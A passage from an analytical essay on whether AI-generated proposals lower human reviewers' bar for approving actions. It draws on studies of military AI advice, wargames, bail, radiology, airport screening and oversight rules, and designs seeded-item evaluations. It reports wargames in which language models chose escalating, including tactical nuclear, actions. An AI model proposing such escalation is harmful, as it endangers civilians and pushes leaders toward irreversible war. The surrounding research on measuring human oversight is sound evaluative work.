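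Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the statistically adjusted rates were 8% and 18%. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes many cases where the AI had agreed with the person's first answer.

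More experienced personnel were sceptical too. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and trusted them more when they came with explanations. This is hard to reconcile with reports that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. People in an experiment face no pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and they know someone is studying them.

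### What would AI propose in a crisis?

None of these experiments varied how many options people received. A December 2023 wargame comes closest to showing what a longer list might add. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 separately managed the same Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI covered many more options, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and public communication. The human players later said they would probably have considered these options, and often adopted them, if an AI or a staff member had suggested them during the game.

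These would have been added actions, since the players hadn't thought of them, but the players gave no sign that they would have accepted them on weaker grounds. The additions also wouldn't have made the committee more warlike. The humans threatened force and used offensive cyber operations, while the AI tried to limit the confrontation. The team playing China then backed down against the humans but attacked Taiwanese islands in the AI's game, so caution was not obviously safer. This was a single game, and its organisers acknowledge that it lacked proper controls.

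Other games suggest that AI would propose more aggressive options. Lamparth and colleagues compared their simulated teams with 214 human experts in 48 teams. The simulated and human teams chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often, but the models could be more aggressive on the rest. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that when newer models played both sides of nuclear crises, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

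The instructions may explain much of this variation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that models avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. The models used those weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the effect of the instructions as a hypothesis. If it is right, a leader who asks an AI how to win will get a more dangerous list of options than one who asks how to end the crisis.

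### Cheaper ways to attack computer systems

AI has made it much easier to find weaknesses in software, as the scans of curl and other open-source projects show. Attackers can use the same ability, and they have little reason to be selective because the harm falls on their victims. When each attempt takes less effort, even attacks that will probably fail become worth trying.

It is harder to tell whether states and criminals now attempt a wider range of attacks. Victims miss or conceal many intrusions, and a rise in reported attacks could come from better detection or more attackers. States also have reasons for restraint that criminals lack, including the risk of retaliation. Finding weaknesses more easily also helps defenders, who can repair them before anyone exploits them.

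Many organisations run the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them at once. The same repair can protect them all, but only if they install it.

### The gravest decisions rarely come from long lists

Sceptics can point out that the most dangerous decisions are very different from reviewing a queue of tax returns. A leader considering nuclear weapons faces one momentous choice among a few options, with advisers who know what is at stake. According to Scale AI, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that choice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* adds that AI simulations could make such decisions safer by testing strategists' assumptions across many more scenarios than people could.

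This objection is strong because the premises rarely all hold in the same case. Long lists are common in audits, benefits and code review, where people can reverse many mistakes or have limited capacity to act. Nuclear war is irreversible and needs no extra capacity, but leaders don't choose it from a list of 1,000 candidates. Mass internment fits the argument better because it involves long lists and lasting harm. In Xinjiang, however, the bar seems to have been low because the government wanted it low.

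Long lists could still affect a nuclear crisis through the smaller decisions that lead up to it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and creating an illusion of certainty. In Tao's description of how this might happen, a false warning leads one country to put its forces on alert, its rival responds, and the response seems to confirm the warning.

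Suppose commanders take 20 minor steps during a crisis, such as moving a ship or probing a network, and each has a 0.5% chance of convincing the rival that an attack is coming. The chance that at least one does so is about 10%. If AI proposals lead commanders to take 60 such steps, that chance rises to 26%, even if every step seems reasonable and nobody has lowered their bar for acting. This increase depends on the added steps being provocative. Most of those the AI added in the Taiwan game were not, although a rival could take even an evacuation of civilians as a sign of war.

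## How could an evaluation detect a lowered bar?

The most direct test is to give people the same machine proposals in a short list and in a long one, and see whether they approve weaker cases in the long one. None of the experiments described so far did this, though a laboratory could do it with a few hundred people. An agency that already uses such software can also learn a lot from its own records, but it is harder to tell from records whether people lowered their bar or the software proposed weaker cases.

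### The same cases in a short list and a long one

The experimenters start with cases whose right answer they know, such as old tax returns that inspectors have since audited. They choose 16 of these, four good and 12 bad, as *seeded items*, the test cases they will use to measure reviewers. Every reviewer judges the same 16. Only the rest of the list and the working conditions differ, and the experimenters assign those at random:

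| Condition | Half the reviewers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the list | 40 cases | 400 cases |
| Share of good candidates | 40% | 10% |
| Description of the list | An unsorted queue | Software recommends acting on every case |
| Time per case | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

Filler cases, which don't count towards the results, bring each list to the right length and mix. For example, the four good seeded items are the only good ones in the short list with 10% good candidates.

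When an organisation starts using software that makes proposals, these conditions tend to change together. Varying them separately shows which of them moves the criterion. The design has 16 combinations but doesn't need 16 full-sized experiments, because every reviewer helps to measure every effect. Finding out whether two conditions reinforce each other takes about four times as many reviewers for an effect of the same size.

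The results also depend on where the seeded items appear in the long list. If they are among the first 40 cases, the results show how people respond to knowing that 360 more are waiting. If they are among the last 40, the results also include the effect of having already judged 360. An organisation could reduce the effect of knowing how many cases remain by handing out the list in small batches, but this might not reduce the effect of having already judged so many.

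Reviewers shouldn't learn during the test whether they were right, because feedback could itself move their bar and few real reviewers get it.

If people use a lower criterion for long lists than for short ones, when the mix of good and bad candidates and the time per case are the same, volume has lowered the bar. The experiment could also show whether people keep the same criterion when the share of good candidates drops from 40% to 10%. If they do, they are probably approving too many candidates, even though they haven't lowered their bar.

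### Why bad test cases are not enough

Suppose evaluators plant only bad candidates, and find that reviewers who used to approve 10% of them now approve 15%. As with Anthropic's planted commands, a lower bar, unread approvals or less skill could explain the change. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations only if they plant good candidates as well:

| | Bad cases approved | Good cases approved | d' | c |
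|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 80% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lower bar, same skill | 15% | 86% | 2.12 | −0.03 |
| About 6% of cases approved unread | 15% | 81% | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Less skill, same criterion | 15% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.22 |

### How many judgements it takes

To detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from F₁ to F₂, evaluators need this many judgements of bad cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)²

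The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 15%, n is about 680. If skill stays the same, that rise corresponds to a fall of about 0.25 in the criterion, within the range Benk and Miller found when they added recommendations to word puzzles.

Adding good cases needn't make the study larger. When people lower their bar, they approve more good cases as well as more bad ones, and a test of the criterion uses both changes. The test needs about 640 judgements per group if half the cases are good, or about 820 if there are three bad cases for every good one, as in the design above. However, 640 judgements per group would measure a change in d' only to within about 0.34 either way, so showing that skill held steady would require a larger study.

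These figures assume that judgements are independent, but a lenient reviewer tends to be lenient about every case. If each reviewer judges m bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, evaluators should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.05 and each reviewer judges 12 bad cases, the study needs about 1,060 judgements instead of 680, from 89 reviewers per group. With 100 bad cases each, it needs about 4,060, from 41 reviewers per group. At this correlation, the study needs at least 35 reviewers per group however many cases each one judges, so recruiting more people helps more than lengthening the test.

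An agency with six reviewers can't do that, but it can have each of them judge both a short list and a long one, in random order, so that lasting differences between reviewers don't affect the comparison. The result applies only to those six, though that may be all the agency wants to know. But reviewers may carry their standard over from the first list to the second, as people seemed to do when they sorted bumpy shapes from rounded ones.

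### Airports already plant test cases

Very few bags at an airport contain a weapon, so it is hard to tell from ordinary work whether a screener would notice one. Many countries therefore require software that adds a pre-recorded picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that supervisors record the share of these fictional threats that each screener detects. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who detects too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at the European airport they studied detected 88% on average.

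This score is only half of what an evaluation needs, since a screener who stopped every bag would get 100%. Airports plant only good candidates, meaning bags that should be searched, whereas Anthropic planted only bad ones. Airports could easily estimate a screener's false-alarm rate too, because almost no real bag contains a gun or a bomb, so the rate is close to the share of real bags she stops on suspicion of one. A tax office can't assume that nearly all its real cases are bad candidates, so it has to plant both kinds.

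Test cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked wrong. The fictional weapon might seem to pass through another object, or lie in plain view on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Such flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot the fakes will get a good score without being good at finding weapons. Before using seeded items, an agency could ask a few people to pick them out of a list. If they do better than chance, the items need more work.

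People may also recognise the tester. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its checkpoint officers by sending people through with hidden weapons. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress. The earlier pass rates had therefore probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. One small airport said it struggled to find testers whom its officers wouldn't recognise.

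Planting cases can change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and told the students so after they answered each one. The students then found more of the Ts in the original 250. The added displays had raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the students improved because Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

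The students rarely reported a T that wasn't there, so they hadn't obviously become more lenient. But in Wolfe's study of skin-lesion images, a run of mostly positive cases with feedback did make people more lenient. An agency that plants mostly good candidates could therefore cause the lower bar it then detects. It should plant few test cases and match the real list's mix of good and bad candidates, even though collecting enough judgements will then take longer. Someone also has to stop any approved test case before anyone acts on it.

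### Success among the added actions

An organisation can learn more from introducing software if it gives the software to some offices before others, in random order. The offices still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose a tax office's audits rise from 200 to 500 a year after it gets the software. Meanwhile, audits at similar offices without the software rise from 200 to 250, and 60% of them still find hidden income.

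| | Audits | Found hidden income | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| With the software | 500 | 240 | 48% |
| Expected without the software | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Added by the software | 250 | 90 | 36% |

In the earlier tax example, audits broke even at a 40% success rate once software had cut the staff time. The office's overall rate of 48% makes its audits still look worthwhile, but the added ones succeed only 36% of the time and do more harm than good. The overall rate doesn't show this because it includes the 150 successes that the office would have had anyway. The 36% is also an average, so the weakest of the added audits must have been worse.

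A low success rate among added actions doesn't prove that the bar has dropped. When the list grew, the reviewer in the worked example went from 38 actions to 170. Only 48 of the 132 added actions (36%) were right, even though she was applying the same standard as before. After she relaxed her standard, 25% of all the actions added since the short list were right. The success rate shows whether the added actions were worth taking, which is often what an organisation most needs to know, but it doesn't show why people took them.

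To find out whether standards have changed, the office can put old cases back into the queue. It takes a random sample from before the software arrived, removes the dates, and has today's reviewers judge the cases again. The sample has to include both approved and rejected cases, because reviewers would reverse a few close decisions in each direction even if the standard hadn't changed. Those reversals should roughly cancel out. If reviewers now approve clearly more of the sample than the office did at the time, and offices without the software don't, the bar has probably dropped.

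### Learning about the cases people left alone

A tax office doesn't learn what it would have found in the returns it didn't audit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, address it in New York City's bail decisions, where the city finds out whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime only if a judge releases him. Judges there receive cases more or less at random, so each sees a similar mix of defendants. If a "supremely lenient" judge released everyone, the city could observe the misconduct rate for the whole group. Even if no such judge exists, the researchers can estimate that rate by extending the trend from stricter to more lenient judges.

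Suppose one judge releases 60% of her defendants, and 12% of those released misbehave. A second releases 75%, of whom 14% misbehave, and a third releases 90%, of whom 16% misbehave. Extending this linear trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a misbehavior rate of about 17.3%, or 173 out of 1,000 defendants. The second judge would release 750 of the 1,000, and 105 of them would misbehave. The 250 she jailed would therefore include the other 68. She jailed 39% of the people who would have misbehaved (68 of 173) and 22% of those who wouldn't have (182 of 827). If jailing is the action, these are estimates of her hit rate and false-alarm rate, and they don't require observing what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

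The real trend may not be a straight line, so the estimate is most reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone. It would be close to useless for an office that audits 2% of returns, because the office would have to extrapolate from 2% to 100%. Such an office would do better to audit a small random sample of the returns its reviewers rejected, though nobody could justify carrying out a random sample of rejected air strikes.

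### Separating skill from standards in real decisions

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) also used random assignment to separate radiologists' skill from their bar for diagnosing pneumonia, with 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. The missing information here is the reverse of a tax office's. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics had pneumonia, but a patient the radiologist wrongly cleared may come back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient returned with pneumonia within ten days.

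Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If they had differed only in their bar for diagnosis, they would have missed fewer. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients. The first diagnoses 90 and misses 15 cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 25. Both had about the same number of sick patients, so the second must have caught about ten fewer. She also made 30 more diagnoses, so she must have diagnosed about 40 more healthy people. The first radiologist couldn't produce these results by moving her bar, so the second is worse at telling who is ill.

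Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists, on average, treat a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist who holds that view and has trouble reading X-rays is right to diagnose more patients, and the less skilled radiologists did set a lower bar for diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia, so requiring all of them to diagnose at the same rate could make care worse.

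The same could happen with a long list of proposals. If reviewers have too little time for each case, their skill drops, and if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they also have good reason to lower their bar. Managers who learned only that the bar had dropped might order reviewers to be stricter, when the reviewers needed more time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) isolates skill in another way, by comparing each bail judge with an algorithm at the same release rate. The judges, in a large mid-Atlantic city, see the algorithm's recommendation and can override it. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the study estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead, using the trend across judges to fill in the outcomes of people she jailed. A judge who overrides the algorithm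 only because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, will match that rate. If her released defendants have a higher misconduct rate, she is choosing the wrong exceptions.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. An auditor could apply the same test to a reviewer who approves 170 of 1,000 proposals by comparing her choices with the 170 that the machine scored highest. If hers succeed no more often, her review determines how many actions people take but doesn't improve the selection.

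### What to record from week to week

Experiments and staggered introductions take planning. An organisation can watch for warning signs in the meantime, though each of them has an innocent explanation:

| Record | Possible sign of a lower bar | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among cases with the same machine score | It rises | The scores have become more reliable |
| Time per case | People approve cases faster than they could read the file | The reviewer had already read it elsewhere |
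| Reasons for rejection | "Weak evidence" disappears while "duplicate" remains | The software proposes fewer weak cases |
| Kinds of action | People take kinds of action that nobody took a year ago | Acting has become cheaper |
| Actions that nobody would have taken without the software | They become more common | Good candidates used to be scarce |

The table omits the overall approval rate because it depends heavily on the quality of the list. Comparing cases with the same score partly corrects for this. If several of the signs in the table appear together, the organisation has good reason to run a test with seeded items.

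The last record, whether people would have acted without the software, is the hardest to obtain because people can only guess when asked. Hiding a random tenth of the proposals for a few months gives a better estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, and people act on 15 of the 100 hidden ones anyway because someone else notices the problem. Reviewers see the other 900 and approve 450. At the same 15% rate, they would have acted on about 135 of those 900 without the software, so about 315 of the 450 approvals, or 70%, are added actions. This method suits only low-stakes proposals, because hiding a possible cancer or a serious security flaw would be wrong.

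An organisation should also record the date of every change in its rules, staffing and software. In Gaza and Somalia, commanders loosened the rules for strikes at around the time they began to rely on AI, so no later analysis of the totals can fully separate the effects of the two changes. Introducing software in stages helps to separate its effect from that of a rule change that affects every office equally. It doesn't help if the new rule takes effect with the software, as when Kentucky's law introduced a recommendation and also required judges to consider risk levels.

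A single memorable event can move the bar too. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A similar event during a study could hide a drop in the bar or be mistaken for one.

Records are useful only if someone collects and reads them. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports sent the TSA no results from their fictional threats, and GAO found that the agency wasn't analysing national trends in the results it did receive.

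### Do AI evaluations test the reviewer?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks mainly measure whether software can do a job by itself. Its framework, from the company Scale AI, measures how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, people would have to check 960 more with the first system than with the second.

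This comes closer to measuring the person and the software together, but it requires a model of the human reviewer. Evaluators can replay saved runs of the software to test a rule for passing finished cases to a person, but a replay can't show whether a real reviewer would become more lenient between her tenth case and her thousandth. To account for that, evaluators would have to measure reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates at the expected workload and include them in the calculation.

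Such measurements are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for investigators, describes human oversight as the safeguard proposed most often in its field and evaluated least. The only directly relevant evidence it found came from ten experts, who accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones.

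Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, medicine and public administration. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. A person can meet these conditions and still approve too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers how an auditor could check compliance with the legal duty. Langer and colleagues had earlier proposed using signal detection theory to describe how well overseers spot errors and how readily they report them.

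One option is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has heard about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are quick, but an organisation could tick every box without its overseers catching any errors. The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor the system for a set time and counting how many faulty outputs they catch and correct. That takes expertise and money, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test as software and staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest testing people when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. European and international bodies were still drafting standards when they wrote, and they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass.

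An auditor could test for a lowered bar by planting known errors among the candidate actions and checking how many the overseer catches, provided the test uses the workload people really face. An overseer who catches nearly every error in a list of 20 may miss most of them in a list of 400.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It offers a template in which an organisation records who watches the system, what they can see and when they may step in. When the researchers tried the template on a hiring system, they noticed that the system's two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A completed template doesn't measure oversight, but it could reveal pressures that lower the bar, such as the productivity targets the paper mentions, which reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

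*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure overriding the software doesn't harm anyone's career. The training should include correct cases too, or people could pass it by rejecting everything.

Airport security offers a precedent for testing people and machines together. According to Grover's 2015 testimony, *Aviation Security*, the TSA first judged its full-body scanners by their performance in the laboratory. The scanners only mark a suspicious spot on an outline of the passenger, and an officer then has to find out what it is. GAO recommended that the TSA measure scanners and officers together before buying the next generation of scanners, and by June 2015 the TSA could show that it had done so.
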